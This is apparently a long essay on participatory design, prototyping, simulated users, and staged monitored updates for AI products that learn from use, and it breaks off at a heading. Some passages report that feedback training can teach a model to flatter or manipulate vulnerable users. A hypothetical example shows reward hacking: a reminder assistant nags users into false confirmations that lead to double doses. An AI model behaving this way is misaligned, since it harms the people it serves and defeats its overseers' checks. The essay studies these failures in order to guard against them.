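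Choosing a fixed limit is also partly a political decision, and testing can't settle that part. Setting the limit at 12 means judging how much disturbance is acceptable in return for how much convenience. Participatory design can help more with that judgement than with how to measure sleep.

### Paying for design after release

Stoimenova and Price divide the arrangements for continuing design into social, organisational and technological ones. Social arrangements keep the product in line with human values, which means studying all its potential users instead of a typical one. Organisational arrangements let a company run its current business while it prepares for change. Technological arrangements require designers to understand the algorithms they work with well enough to discuss them with engineers.

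Design agencies usually bill by the hour and leave when the project is finished, so nobody pays them to check how the product has changed since. Stoimenova and Price's most concrete proposal is a retainer, a fee that the client pays every quarter or year. This would cover scheduled audits of the product, and the agency would charge separately for major updates.

A retainer would be useful because it pays for attention during the period when a learning product can go wrong, but a quarterly schedule is slow. A product that updates weekly goes through 13 versions between audits, and one that updates every five hours goes through more than 430. The auditors couldn't examine every version, so they would have to compare the current one with the original release and be ready to audit early if monitoring triggered an alarm.

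The agency may also lack independence. If it designed the product, it has a reason to judge its own work leniently, and a client who dislikes a report can decline to renew the contract. The fee also pays the professionals, but the article proposes no payment for users who spend their own time explaining what has gone wrong.

Stoimenova and Price present these arrangements as a proposal, which they support with reasoning and examples. They do not report on a team that maintained a product this way, or compare such a product with one maintained differently. They call for more research on each part of the proposal and suggest that designers begin with small experiments.

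### The Aarhus framework

*Participatory AI* is a more detailed attempt to bring the Scandinavian tradition to AI. Nearly 50 researchers, most at Aarhus University in Denmark, developed it over about a year through a discussion group and seven workshops. They took five principles from earlier participatory design and illustrated them with five projects.

| Principle | What it asks of a design team | Illustration |
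|---|---|---|
| Mutual learning | Designers learn how people work, and users learn what AI can do | Teachers and language researchers developed classroom tools together |
| Future alternatives | Consider several possible systems, and the option of refusing one | Wikipedia editors chose a tool that suggests links over one that edits by itself |
| Artifact ecologies | Study the tools and habits that people already have | The Wikipedia tool marks sentences on the ordinary page |
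| Empowerment and mediation | Strengthen groups as well as individuals, and treat AI as their instrument | Farmers choose where to put the sensors behind their weather forecasts |
| Emancipatory practices and democracy | Recognise conflicts of interest and give weaker groups a say | Quality inspectors at LEGO depend less on manuals and supervisors |

The LEGO example shows that a project can apply the last principle only weakly in practice. Elmqvist and colleagues acknowledge that the project had no deep democratic aspects. Workers rejected augmented-reality glasses and got a display in the table surface instead, but the researchers alone chose the AI methods.

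The framework adds four challenges that make AI different from earlier software:

- Specialisation: developers adapt a general model to a task through data and feedback, so its behaviour is hard for outsiders to predict or contest.
- Multimodality and distributed ecosystems: text, voices, images and sensor readings pass through many services, and people lose track of where their data go.
- Emergent behaviour: nobody can fully specify the outputs in advance, so people have to keep deciding which ones are acceptable.
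- Human augmentation: more automation saves effort but leaves fewer occasions for people to guide or correct the system.

All four are relevant to products that learn from their users, especially the remarks on emergent behaviour. Elmqvist and colleagues argue that the design of a feedback loop, including what it measures and who interprets the results, should be open to participation.

The project in Danish schools went furthest in this direction. Teachers of Danish had seen AI mainly as something students used to cheat. Over several months, high-school teachers worked with education and language researchers on tools that show how a language model works. In one activity, students read sentences from Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales, discuss the feeling each expresses and label it. The labels are then used to train a model. The project also combines data from different classrooms to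 train stronger models, and shares them with the classes that contributed.

Unlike the listener who skips a song, these students know that their labels will change the model, argue about what the labels should be, and test the result. Their participation also continued after the first tools were ready. The researchers kept a long partnership with one school and ran workshops for teachers from others, and teachers uploaded new datasets and shared new uses. But the teachers have no formal body that governs the shared models, and Elmqvist and colleagues cite the difficulty of spreading the work beyond the pilot school as a limitation.

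In the farming project, a start-up offered local weather forecasts based on machine learning. It showed farmers prototypes in workshops, and a local farmer on its advisory board continues to guide the product. Farmers were used to weather maps with sharp edges. The start-up's maps looked blurred because they showed probabilities, and some users were likely to think this meant a worse forecast. The company settled on a design between the two styles.

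A sharper map may please farmers and still hide how uncertain the forecast is, much as a flattering answer pleases a chatbot's user. The start-up says the new design remains faithful to the model's output, but finding out whether it is safe would require testing whether farmers who see it make worse decisions about when to spray or harvest.

Farmers place and maintain the weather stations, and a farmer has served on the board, but the company owns the stations and the data. Large farms are also better equipped to profit from the forecasts. Farmers kept participating after launch, but the company kept control over what the product learns.

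Elmqvist and colleagues conclude from the five projects that early participation saves money later, because it prevents unwanted features and expensive changes. This is plausible, but they did not compare costs with projects that skipped early participation. They chose projects that at least one author knew well, and say that the cases illustrate the framework and are not evidence for it. The preliminary study of the Wikipedia tool included only five editors, all of whom had already been involved in AI development on Wikipedia.

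### Late, brief and mostly advisory

The Aarhus projects gave participants more influence than usual. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Yang and colleagues examined 80 research papers that described participatory work on an AI system and interviewed 12 people who had written such papers.

| What the project did | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Let participants influence the user interface | 80 |
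| Met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Let participants help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Let participants influence the model, its objective or its decision thresholds | 8 |
| Involved members of the community from beginning to end | 3 |

In 74 projects, the leaders chose who took part. One interviewee admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". None of the projects let participants decide against using AI, because all had started as AI projects.

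In *Power and Public Participation in AI*, Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023) reached a similar conclusion using Arnstein's ladder, a 1969 scale that ranks forms of participation by how much power they give citizens. Most of the research they examined informed or consulted people without sharing control with them, and it was often hard to tell from the papers how much power participants had. The two reviews may cover many of the same papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate samples would be. Both also predate the current generation of products.

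Companies seem to do no better. *Going public* (2023), based on interviews with practitioners, found that commercial AI laboratories take a piecemeal approach to participation that gives participants no power to decide and has little ongoing effect. The practitioners believed in participation, but it was expensive and happened in isolated parts of the company, and nobody had an incentive to be open about it.

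Consulting people once, early on, is even less useful for a product that learns than for a locked one, because the product soon changes from the version they commented on. Delgado and colleagues ask when and how often to involve people in a system that constantly adapts, but do not answer the question.

Some teams have tried to save time by training a model on participants' preferences and letting it vote on their behalf. Those preferences can change while the team is still collecting them. In one project on allocating resources, participants first thought about their own access and later gave weight to poverty and income. The researcher compared modelling their values to "trying to hit a moving target". A product that consulted such a model for a year might be following opinions its users no longer hold.

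Delgado and colleagues recommend that a team state in advance which decisions participants can influence and how much their views will count. They don't conclude that every project must hand over full control. For a learning product, the team could state that a user group may veto a new feedback signal but only advise on the choice of model. Users could later check whether the company had kept its word.

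### When participation exploits people

Sloane and colleagues distinguish three forms of participation, which are work, consultation and justice. By justice they mean long partnerships that benefit both sides. They warn against "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses the appearance of involvement to make its plans look legitimate. They argue from examples and do not measure how often this happens, but the findings on commercial laboratories give their argument some support.

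Their remedies begin with consent. A service should tell people when it uses their behaviour for training, offer a way to refuse or an alternative, and pay those who choose to contribute. The large chatbots' practice of training on user data unless people opt out falls well short of this.

Paying people for every rating could make the training data worse, since it would attract users who rate quickly and carelessly or who open many accounts. Paying them for time in a meeting or a test session avoids most of that problem. It also suits contributions that need thought, such as explaining why a cheerful answer was harmful.

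Money doesn't remove every burden of participation. Elmqvist and colleagues cite research that found data projects can force people from minorities to justify their experiences in terms researchers accept, even when the project aims at social justice. Delgado and colleagues conclude that poor participation is sometimes worse than none, because it can take people's time, leave existing power relations unchanged and prevent something better.

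### The limits of influence over general models

Most of the projects described so far dealt with one application. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) considers foundation models, the large general models on which companies build many different products. It argues that these models have a *participatory ceiling*, a limit on how much any affected community can shape them.

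The ceiling on participation has two causes. First, a handful of wealthy organisations control the models and have little reason to share that control. Second, useful participation depends on knowledge of a particular setting, while the developers want a model that works everywhere. A teacher can say a great deal about the risks of an AI tutor in her classroom, but she has much less to go on when asked whether a model should value being respectful above conveying clear intentions.

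Suresh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults to vote on principles for a language model. The company kept the principles that had wide agreement and dropped the more controversial ones, such as those about whether the model should put the individual or the common good first. The developers, rather than the participants, decided how to treat disagreement.

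They propose adding a layer between the general model and the finished product, which they call a *subfloor*, after the level surface that carpenters lay on a foundation. It would hold shared data, tests and rules for one field, and a charity, a union or a local authority could run it. For software that writes up conversations between doctors and patients, for example, patient organisations could collect speech in dialects that the general model handles badly, adapt a shared model, and test it for harms they know about, such as those affecting Black mothers. Each clinic would then decide with its patients whether to use the software.

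This case is hypothetical, like the other two in the paper, although the researchers discussed each with an expert in the field. The subfloor would save each clinic from repeating the same tests, and it gives participants a definite subject. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that it also spreads responsibility across more organisations, and that a very large subfloor could become as remote as the companies below it.

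If the developer replaces the general model, the patient organisations have to repeat their tests, and the clinics have to wait for the results or use an untested combination. The scheme therefore depends on the developer giving advance notice and keeping the old version available in the meantime, which it may refuse to do for one small charity. Suresh and colleagues expect organisations that represent a substantial part of an industry to be harder to ignore.

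Elmqvist and colleagues largely accept the ceiling on participation. They limit their framework mostly to systems built on top of foundation models, because no community process could overcome the cost and scale of training one. But they don't think participation must stay small, and cite a project in which people without formal training helped create translation data and tests for more than 30 African languages. The project shows that many people can contribute to building AI, but not that they can govern a product that keeps changing.

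They also doubt that companies will share power voluntarily, and look to law and unions. The EU's AI Act gives affected people a right to complain and, in some cases, to an explanation, but no role in design. European data protection law goes slightly further. A company that plans high-risk data processing must assess its effects and ask the people concerned for their views "where appropriate", which gives the company a lot of discretion over whether to ask. Unions could bargain over how an employer's AI systems learn, as earlier unions did over computers, but today's agreements largely leave out system design.

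### Keeping people involved

Even willing participants run out of time. In *Designing AI for Online-to-Offline Safety Risks with Young Women*, Zytko and Aljasim (2022) worked with young women on AI that would warn dating-app users about dangerous meetings. They planned four sessions to avoid rushing anyone. By the end, the group still had not begun to build a model, so the researchers had to start a separate study with mostly new participants.

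Some of what the first group meant is lost at each such handover, because the researchers have to interpret its ideas for the second. The loss could be serious here, since the women disagreed widely about what makes a meeting risky. Some of their models used the crime rate at the meeting place, while others used the number of people attending or reviews from other women.

Design work on a product that keeps learning has no last session, so nobody can take part in every stage. Suppose a company recruits a panel of 12 users and one in ten remaining members leaves each month. After a year, three or four of the original members would be left (12 × 0.9^12 = 3.4). The company could plan for this by giving members one-year terms and replacing three of them every quarter. Nine people at each quarterly meeting would then remember the previous one, and newcomers could read a written record of why the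 group had set each limit. New members would also judge the product by a standard it had not yet influenced.

None of the studies above tested a standing panel of this kind on a product that learns from use, so the idea is an extrapolation from the research. Managers could overrule a panel that only advised, as OpenAI's managers overruled the testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update. A panel would be more useful if it could delay a release until the company answered an objection in writing, at least for products that don't update every few hours.

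A panel is also too small to find rare harms by itself. If 2% of users are vulnerable to a particular kind of manipulation, a random group of 12 has about a 78% chance of including none of them (0.98^12). The company would have to recruit such people deliberately. It would also need some people who have stopped using the product and some who never used it but are affected by it, such as someone whose partner asked a chatbot to settle their quarrel. Their knowledge can then guide what the company monitors among everyone else.

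## Prototyping a product that will change in use

A user panel can comment only on behaviour that someone has already encountered, and by then it may have harmed people. Designers usually look for problems earlier, by making rough versions of a product and watching people try them. A prototype of a kettle or a booking form is close to what people will still be using next year, but a learning product changes, so designers need to know how it might behave after months of use.

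### What ordinary design methods take for granted

Designers start with sketches, which are quick enough to make that they can be thrown away, and then build prototypes, from paper mock-ups to working software and hardware. When the technology doesn't exist yet, they can use the Wizard of Oz method, in which, as Baudoux and Gronier explain, a person plays the machine without the user's knowledge. In a user test, designers watch people attempt a task with one of these versions and note what goes wrong.

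| Method | What it can reveal | What it assumes about behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sketch | Whether people understand the idea | One picture can stand for what every user will see |
| Clickable mock-up | Where people get lost | The same tap opens the same screen next month |
| Wizard of Oz | How people treat a machine that seems intelligent | The finished model will respond as the hidden person does |
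| User test | Mistakes and confusion during a session | People and product will behave later as they did that day |

In 2015 and 2016 Stoimenova worked with a team at a large European airline that tested a new boarding procedure on a real flight. Passengers queued in the wrong lane and wondered whether the boarding call was genuine, so the team changed the set-up during the test. Everyone boarded on time. The test was informative because the procedure changed only when the team changed it. If the signs had changed automatically according to where people queued, the team would also have had to test how they changed.

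4TU.Design United's *Designing Responsible AI Systems*, a web page about Stoimenova's research, argues that existing design methods suit tangible things that stay the same. This is a little too sweeping, because web designers have revised live products for decades. But they made each change themselves and could test it before release.

### Uncertain abilities and too many outputs

*Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design* (Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2020) traces what makes AI harder to design with than other complicated technology to two sources. Designers are uncertain what an AI system will be able to do, especially before anyone has built it, and the system may produce more kinds of output than anyone can sketch. The paper draws on the researchers' own design projects, their studies of practitioners and their teaching.

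Yang and colleagues use these two difficulties to sort AI systems into four levels. Level 1 systems, such as face detectors, learn from a fixed set of data and have a few possible outputs. Ordinary methods work for them. Level 4 systems, such as search engines, news feeds and automatic email replies, keep learning after release and produce open-ended outputs. Levels 2 and 3 lie in between.

At Level 4, the system's performance changes as people use it, and designers can't anticipate when it will fail. Engineers can't predict this for them either, because they don't know how use will alter performance. A realistic test may therefore require releasing the product. Rule-based simulators are prototypes that follow written instructions such as "if the user asks for a restaurant, show three". Yang and colleagues found that these work at Levels 1 and 2 but not at Levels 3 and 4.

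The levels measure how hard a system is to design, not how dangerous it is. In Yang's doctoral thesis, *Profiling Artificial Intelligence as a Material for User Experience Design* (2020), the Level 1 example is software that helps doctors make life-and-death treatment decisions, and the Level 4 example generates text for writers. A company could prototype the medical system with familiar methods and still need far stricter safety tests for it than for the writing tool.

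The framework comes from a synthesis of cases, so it explains difficulties that designers reported but doesn't show how common they are. It also predates ChatGPT. Designers can now try a powerful language model by typing to it, which reduces uncertainty about what it can do today but not about what it will do after learning from its users.

### Designers and engineers at work

Designers often call technology a material, like wood or fabric, whose properties they should explore before making anything. *Towards A Process Model for Co-Creating AI Experiences* (2021) points out that this works for a radio tag, whose range a designer can measure in advance, but less well for AI, which does not exist as a material before the design work begins. If the product learns from its users, the AI also keeps changing after the design work ends.

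Software teams usually let designers handle the interface and engineers handle the system behind it. *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (2022) warns that this division can fail when a system adapts through feedback and its outputs vary, since the interface then has to prepare users for behaviour the designers haven't seen. Teams work around the division with what the researchers call "leaky abstractions", which are rough prototypes and raw data that expose details each side would normally keep to itself.

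Such details help designers apply design guidelines. Microsoft's advice to "update and adapt cautiously", for example, is of little use to a designer who doesn't know what triggers an update.

Feng, Coppock and McDonald (2023), in *How Do UX Practitioners Communicate AI as a Design Material?*, tested what happens when designers train a model themselves. They recruited 21 designers and 6 researchers who work in user experience, almost all in the United States. Seven of the 27 had designed with AI before. Each participant spent about ten minutes learning Teachable Machine, a Google website for training simple models, then designed a product that classifies images and prepared a presentation for colleagues.

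Experimenting with the model gave participants more common ground with engineers, and they identified specific risks and next steps. They still struggled to explain some AI concepts. Feng and colleagues attribute this partly to gaps in knowledge and partly to designers and engineers judging success differently. An engineer may be satisfied with 95% accuracy, while a designer wants to know what happens to the person who gets a wrong answer. The researchers suggest drawing a user's path through the product with probabilities attached, so that both groups can discuss the same diagram.

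Two-hour sessions with an image classifier are a limited test, though, because the model changed only when the participant retrained it and nobody used the resulting product. *ProtoAI*, a research tool that puts a model's real outputs into interface designs, is similarly limited to showing the current model's mistakes, although these include mistakes designers would probably leave out if they invented the examples.

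Exercises can at least make designers think about how an AI product learns. In *Grasping AI*, Murray-Rust, Lupetti and colleagues (2023) gave nine short exercises to 100 design students at Delft University of Technology, who worked in 28 groups. Acting out an AI system or describing it through metaphors made questions about its training, privacy and autonomy more tangible to the students. The groups' written reactions and interviews with 12 student volunteers and 7 coaches show that students found the exercises useful, but not that they designed safer products.

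### Stoimenova's cycle

Stoimenova proposes a model for prototyping AI during early design, before a company has built the system. It relies on *abduction*, which means reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation. For example, if a car won't start, the driver might guess that the tank is empty. The guess could be wrong, so someone has to check it.

The model has three steps:

purpose + data → frame

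frame + mode of action + intended use → prototype

prototype + observed use → outcomes

Stoimenova illustrates the steps with an imaginary developer whose purpose is to help people with chronic kidney disease feel in control of their health. The developer gathers data by interviewing patients, and learns that their medicines can raise the potassium in their blood to fatal levels and that checking it takes a laboratory test. The developer then forms a *frame*, a way of seeing the problem that suggests how to solve it: if patients could check their potassium regularly, doctors could adjust their medicines while the patients stayed at home. Forming a frame takes *explanatory abduction*, a guess about what explains the data.

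Next, the developer decides what the system should do (its mode of action) and how patients should use it. A neural network could estimate potassium from the heart's electrical signals, which a patient would record by wearing a wristband. The prototype is a rough version of this wristband. This step uses *innovative abduction*, in which the designer knows the desired result and has to guess both what could produce it and how to use it.

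Finally, patients wear the wristband for a month with little guidance. One may feel more in control, while another may start to worry with their partner about every insignificant change in the readings. Stoimenova calls learning from such a trial *manipulative abduction*, or "thinking through doing", a term from the philosopher of science Lorenzo Magnani. The developer handles or tries out an object and notices possibilities they would have missed by thinking alone.

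The team then starts another round, using the unwelcome outcomes and the new data. After each step, it checks the result against its requirements and values, which it writes down so that others can later examine them for bias. The product's purpose usually stays the same, but it can change. Flickr, for example, began as an online game whose photo-sharing tool became its most popular feature.

The model's first version did not include intended use. Stoimenova added it after seeing a student team define it in every round, and it may be the most useful part of the model for safety. A team that has written down how it expects people to use a product can recognise when they use it differently. Without that record, the team can easily decide afterwards that it had more or less expected whatever happened.

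### A fitness app that people obeyed

The team of three students applied the model during a 20-week master's course at Delft in 2020. They wanted to help people keep up healthy routines. They interviewed five people, then built a mock-up of a fitness app and used the Wizard of Oz method to make it seem to work. Over four rounds they recorded 11 intended and unintended outcomes.

In the first round, participants felt in control of their routines but didn't find the advice personal. The students guessed that if the app made deliberate mistakes, people would correct it and so teach it their preferences. Some participants refused to teach it, and others gave in to its suggestions, including one who disliked seafood but agreed to try it after seeing an appetising picture.

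The team did not want people to follow the app blindly, so in the third round it made the suggestions harder to accept by including extreme workouts and laborious recipes. People still went along with some of them. One participant planned to make a dish that took eight hours to prepare at the weekend. Another tried to work out what he had said that led the app to treat him as vegetarian. In the fourth round, the team made the advice openly provocative to get people to reflect on their choices.

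These discoveries were valuable for such a cheap prototype. They also show a hazard in the students' solution. An app that recommends excessive exercise to learn what someone dislikes could injure a person who follows the advice.

However, the prototype did not learn from its users. The students revised it by hand between rounds, so they saw people yield to the app but not what the app would have learned from that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of the suggested meals are seafood, and a user who dislikes seafood politely accepts all of those and half of the others. Each week the app sets the share of seafood to its share of the meals accepted the week before. The share rises to 33% after the first week (2 out of every 6 accepted meals), then to 50%, 67% and, after the fourth week, 80%.

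A hidden "wizard" could apply that rule by hand while the team watches to see when the user objects. This would show the effects of one known rule, but a real model might learn something else from the same behaviour. Yang and colleagues identified this weakness in rule-based simulators.

### An in-car assistant and the bicycle

The second project lasted five months in 2021 and involved a large carmaker that Stoimenova doesn't name. She was the principal designer and worked with two designers from the company and one of her supervisors. Charging an electric car took between 40 minutes and 12 hours, and many owners couldn't do it at home. The team decided to help these owners "charge as they go", adding just enough power for the next trip while doing something else.

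Two people who had just bought electric cars tried six successive prototypes over three months, and Stoimenova interviewed each person seven times. The first prototype asked them to teach the car their routine by filming how they charged it. They filmed it in detail, but became anxious about charging costs, finding a charger, and whether the system had understood them. One worried that a hacker could use the home address and calendar stored in the car to tell burglars when the house was empty.

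For the fourth round, the team considered ways to motivate the owners more. Stoimenova objected to nudging people by exploiting their biases, so the prototype instead showed how different charging habits would affect the battery. The owners still felt unprepared for their journeys. They also chose the car over the bicycle so that they could charge as they went, which the team recorded as an unintended side effect.

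A product that learned from charging records could easily have counted this as success. More short charging sessions would have looked like people adopting the new habit, and a reward based on those sessions would have encouraged the extra driving. The bicycle would not have appeared in the records. The team found out by talking to the owners, and in the next round tried to build their trust by involving them in making the suggestions.

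After six rounds, the owners still found it hard to charge as they went. The team then proposed a new purpose, to stop people from occupying chargers they no longer needed, perhaps by letting drivers unplug one another's cars once they had finished charging. Two participants could not have shown how that would work on a busy street, where each person's behaviour depends on what dozens of others do.

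### What two design projects can't establish

Both projects show that a team can use the model to discover surprises, but no comparable team worked without it, so it's unclear whether teams find more with it than with ordinary prototyping. Stoimenova taught the model to the students and advised them every two weeks. In the car project she was also the main designer and analysed all the data, so the discoveries could be due to her skill rather than the model.

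The samples were also tiny, so they could easily miss a fault that affects only a few people, as a small user panel could. Even if one of those people takes part, the fault may not appear during the test. Harms that take a year of use to develop can't appear in a three-month study.

Neither concept became a product with a model that retrained on its users. Stoimenova presents the work as building a theory for others to test, and says it is highly speculative that it could guide retraining after release. She predicts that developers of any background will follow the same steps once they have a basic concept. A fair test would be to give several teams the same brief, have half of them use her model, and compare the problems they foresee with those that appear after release.

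### Language models as test users

Companies rarely have a year to watch people use a prototype, but a language model can simulate hundreds of users quickly and cheaply. Each simulated user could have its own history and react to the product over many sessions, with retraining in between. Williams and colleagues used simulated users in roughly this way to show that training on feedback can produce manipulation. Simulation is therefore good for showing that a failure is possible, but estimating how often it will happen to real people requires simulated users who behave like them.

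So far, simulated users often don't behave like real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent serves a customer. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike, and they rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. They also gave more positive feedback than people did, which is a serious fault when they are used to study products that learn from approval.

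Better simulators can reduce the problem. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a review, describes models that Naous and colleagues trained on real conversations to write as users do, instead of asking an assistant to play the user. Assistants performed substantially worse with these more realistic simulated users. The review also cites evidence that simulators imitate some demographic groups and dialects less faithfully than others. A company that relied on simulators could miss harm to the same people its other tests had neglected.

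A more basic difference is that real people can leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that simulated users are usually given a goal they can't decline. Google researchers told simulated shoppers to quit if they became too annoyed, but the shoppers still didn't behave entirely like the people in 4,146 real shopping conversations.

User departures matter even more when a product learns from feedback. If 30 of 100 users dislike a new, flattering tone and stay to complain, the next version learns from their complaints. If they leave instead, the other 70 supply all the feedback, and training makes the product more flattering. A simulation in which nobody leaves would predict that the tone gets corrected, when the real product would get worse.

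*SimulatorArena* (2025) compared ratings based on simulated users with human ratings of AI assistants and reached a more favourable conclusion, that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluations. This is compatible with the evidence that simulators are too lenient. A simulator that adds ten points to every version's score still ranks the versions correctly, so a designer who only wants to know which version is better can ignore the error.

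But a simulator's error may differ between versions. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately made a simulated user give one agent more favourable feedback than the others. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but three existing sets of checks on simulators failed to detect it. Suppose people would give an old version 70 points and a new one 68. A simulator that adds 10 points to the old version and 13 to the new one would put the worse version ahead, 81 to 80, and could still pass those checks.

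All these comparisons concern single tasks or conversations. Simulating a year of use would also require the simulated people to change, for instance by trusting the product more and checking it less. If designers set the speed of that change in advance, the result depends heavily on their guess, just as the notification app's final number depends on how strongly each notification raises demand. Designers could run the simulation with many different guesses to find out which ones lead to harm, then check those first against real users' behavior.

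Cursor avoids having to simulate users by training its programming agent on live use. Jackson and colleagues write that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it, and that models of users unavoidably introduce error. Their argument is about training, but it also applies to safety tests. Testing with real users removes that error but exposes them to the product's faults. A programmer can reject a bad edit, whereas a driver who trusts an in-car assistant's bad advice may be stranded with an empty battery. The more a mistake could harm the user, the stronger the case for trying an imperfect simulation first.

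## Combining the methods in one update cycle

Simulated users can expose some faults before anyone is hurt, but they can't decide what a product should learn. Elmqvist and colleagues want the people affected by the product to share in that decision for as long as it is in use, so those people's participation has to fit around retraining, tests and releases. The following example, which uses an imaginary product and made-up figures, shows how this might work.

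A company sells a home assistant that reminds older people to take their medicines, and 400,000 people use it. At the set time, a speaker announces that, say, the blood pressure tablet is due. The person may answer "I've taken it", "later" or "be quiet", or not answer. Once a month the company retrains the model on these replies so the assistant learns when and how to speak.

### One update from start to finish

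| Step | What contributes | Who decides | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose what it may learn | Participatory design | A panel of users, relatives, nurses and pharmacists, with a veto over feedback signals | The company rewards whatever is easiest to record |
| Set limits | Regulation | The head of clinical safety, and a regulator if the product counts as a medical device | Small updates add up to a dangerous one |
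| Collect feedback | User research | Users choose what to share; researchers choose whom to interview | Satisfied replies hide harm |
| Retrain | Machine learning | Engineers | New errors appear where people had learned to trust the product |
| Test | Prototyping with simulated users | Testers who don't report to the product team | Known faults reach people's homes |
| Release in stages | Randomised comparison | The head of clinical safety, using pass marks set beforehand | A bad version reaches everyone at once |
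| Monitor | Live measurement | Software stops the update; an engineer on duty investigates | Harm appears only in real use |
| Notify | Human-computer interaction | Interface designers, after trying the wording on the panel | People keep habits that suited the old version |
| Roll back | Engineering and regulation | The engineer on duty, without waiting for a meeting | Harm continues while managers discuss it |

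The company first wants to reward the reply "I've taken it". A nurse on the panel points out that some of her patients say this only to silence the speaker. The panel accepts the signal only if the company also supplies pillboxes that record each opening. The company uses these records to check for harm but not for training, because any measurement in the reward is open to reward hacking. It also pays the panel members and keeps a programmer available to act on their decisions, which is a small-scale form of infrastructuring.

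The assistant may change its wording and tone, and may move a reminder by up to 30 minutes. It may never change a dose or leave out a reminder. The panel says it worries most about double doses. The head of clinical safety then decides that the rate of double doses in any group the panel has named may not rise more than one percentage point above the rate under the first release. An American company whose product counted as a medical device could propose such limits in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

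Retraining then causes a problem nobody foresaw. The new version repeats each reminder until the user says "I've taken it", because repetition produces more of those replies. It still names the right medicine at the right time, so its update compatibility with the old version is nearly perfect. It also does well with the simulated users, who always remember whether they have taken a tablet.

Testing one reminder at a time would miss the fault too. A fourth reminder in 20 minutes sounds harmless by itself, but someone with a poor memory may conclude that they forgot the tablet and take another. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic made a similar criticism of current safety tests in November 2026, saying that single prompts may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

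The company gives the new version to a random share of users for a month. It tells them, and any relative or nurse they have named, that the assistant now speaks up more often. The notice does little for people who won't remember it, so their protection depends on the pillbox records. When the records show a clear rise in double doses among people with memory problems, the software returns everyone to the previous version.

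The company also deletes every note that the withdrawn version stored during the trial, such as "responds well to repeated reminders". Some users have learned to say "I've taken it" at once, whether or not they have. Their replies would mislead the next round of training, so the company leaves them out until they match the pillbox records again. Before the next cycle, the panel adds a limit of two repeat reminders per dose.

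### How many users it takes to see the harm

The company in this story noticed the harm because it was counting the right people. Suppose that 1% of users take a double dose in a month under the old version. Under the new one, the rate is still 1% for most people but rises to 5% among the 2% with serious memory problems. The overall rate is then

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 5% = 1.08%.

A standard formula gives the number of people the company must observe with each version to detect a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂:

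n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally safe. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For all users together, the formula gives

7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0107) / 0.0008² ≈ 252,000.

Both versions together would need about 504,000 users, more than the company has. For people with serious memory problems alone, it gives

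7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0475) / 0.04² ≈ 280.

People with memory problems make up 2% of users, so a random sample of 14,000 per version should contain 280 of them. The company would expect about 140 users of the old version to double-dose and 151 users of the new one, a difference that chance could easily produce. Among people with memory problems, it would expect 3 and 14. The formula slightly underestimates the sample needed when an expected count is as low as 3. A standard correction raises the number of people with memory problems needed from 280 to about 330, which requires 16,500 users per version.

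The company still has to know which group to examine. It could test every group it can think of, but 20 independent tests at 5% significance have a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm about a harmless update (1 − 0.95^20). Tests strict enough to prevent this would require nearly twice as many people in each group. A nurse who has watched patients take a tablet twice can narrow the search to one or two groups.

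The nurse can also explain why a second tablet matters more than a late one. *Science of Safe AI* uses the example of a robot that spills water to show that the amount of harm depends on the person affected. A spill is a smaller problem in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. But if the nurse has 30 patients with memory problems, she would see only one or two double doses a month even under the bad version, and couldn't tell whether the update had caused them. Participants can say which group to watch and what counts as harm, but measurement is needed to show whether the harm is happening.

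### The privacy cost of finding vulnerable people

Counting double doses among people with memory problems requires a list of who they are. Anyone who stole the list would have the names of people who are easy to deceive. The model could misuse it too. Williams and colleagues showed that training on feedback can teach a model to single out a vulnerable 2% of users. The company should therefore keep list membership out of the model's input and training data. People on the list may also forget that they agreed to be on it, so the company would have to ask them again from time to time, with someone they trust present.

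A company can protect privacy better if it accepts a larger test.

| Whom the company compares | Change in rate | Group members per version | Users per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1% → 1.08% | 252,000 | 252,000 |
| The vulnerable 2%, identified by diagnosis | 1% → 5% | 280 | 14,000 |
| A broader 4% that includes all of them | 1% → 3% | 765 | 19,000 |
| Only the quarter of them who volunteer the information | 1% → 5% | 280 | 56,000 |

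The broader group might be people over 85 who take several medicines. Being in that group reveals much less about a person than a diagnosis of dementia does. If the group actually included all the vulnerable people, needing 5,000 extra users per version would be a small burden. Relying on volunteers is a greater burden, and volunteers may have milder problems than people who don't volunteer.

A pharmacy could keep the list so that the company doesn't have to. It would send the company four numbers: how many group members had each version, and how many people with each version took a double dose. It should withhold totals for very small places, where one case could identify a person.

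Anthropic offers businesses a similar separation. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage. *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) reports that Anthropic receives data about the monitoring but can't read the prompts or answers. The customer pays for the storage, and its security team reads the flagged conversations. Employees therefore have no privacy from their employer, just as the pharmacy would still know who had dementia.

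### Users as auditors

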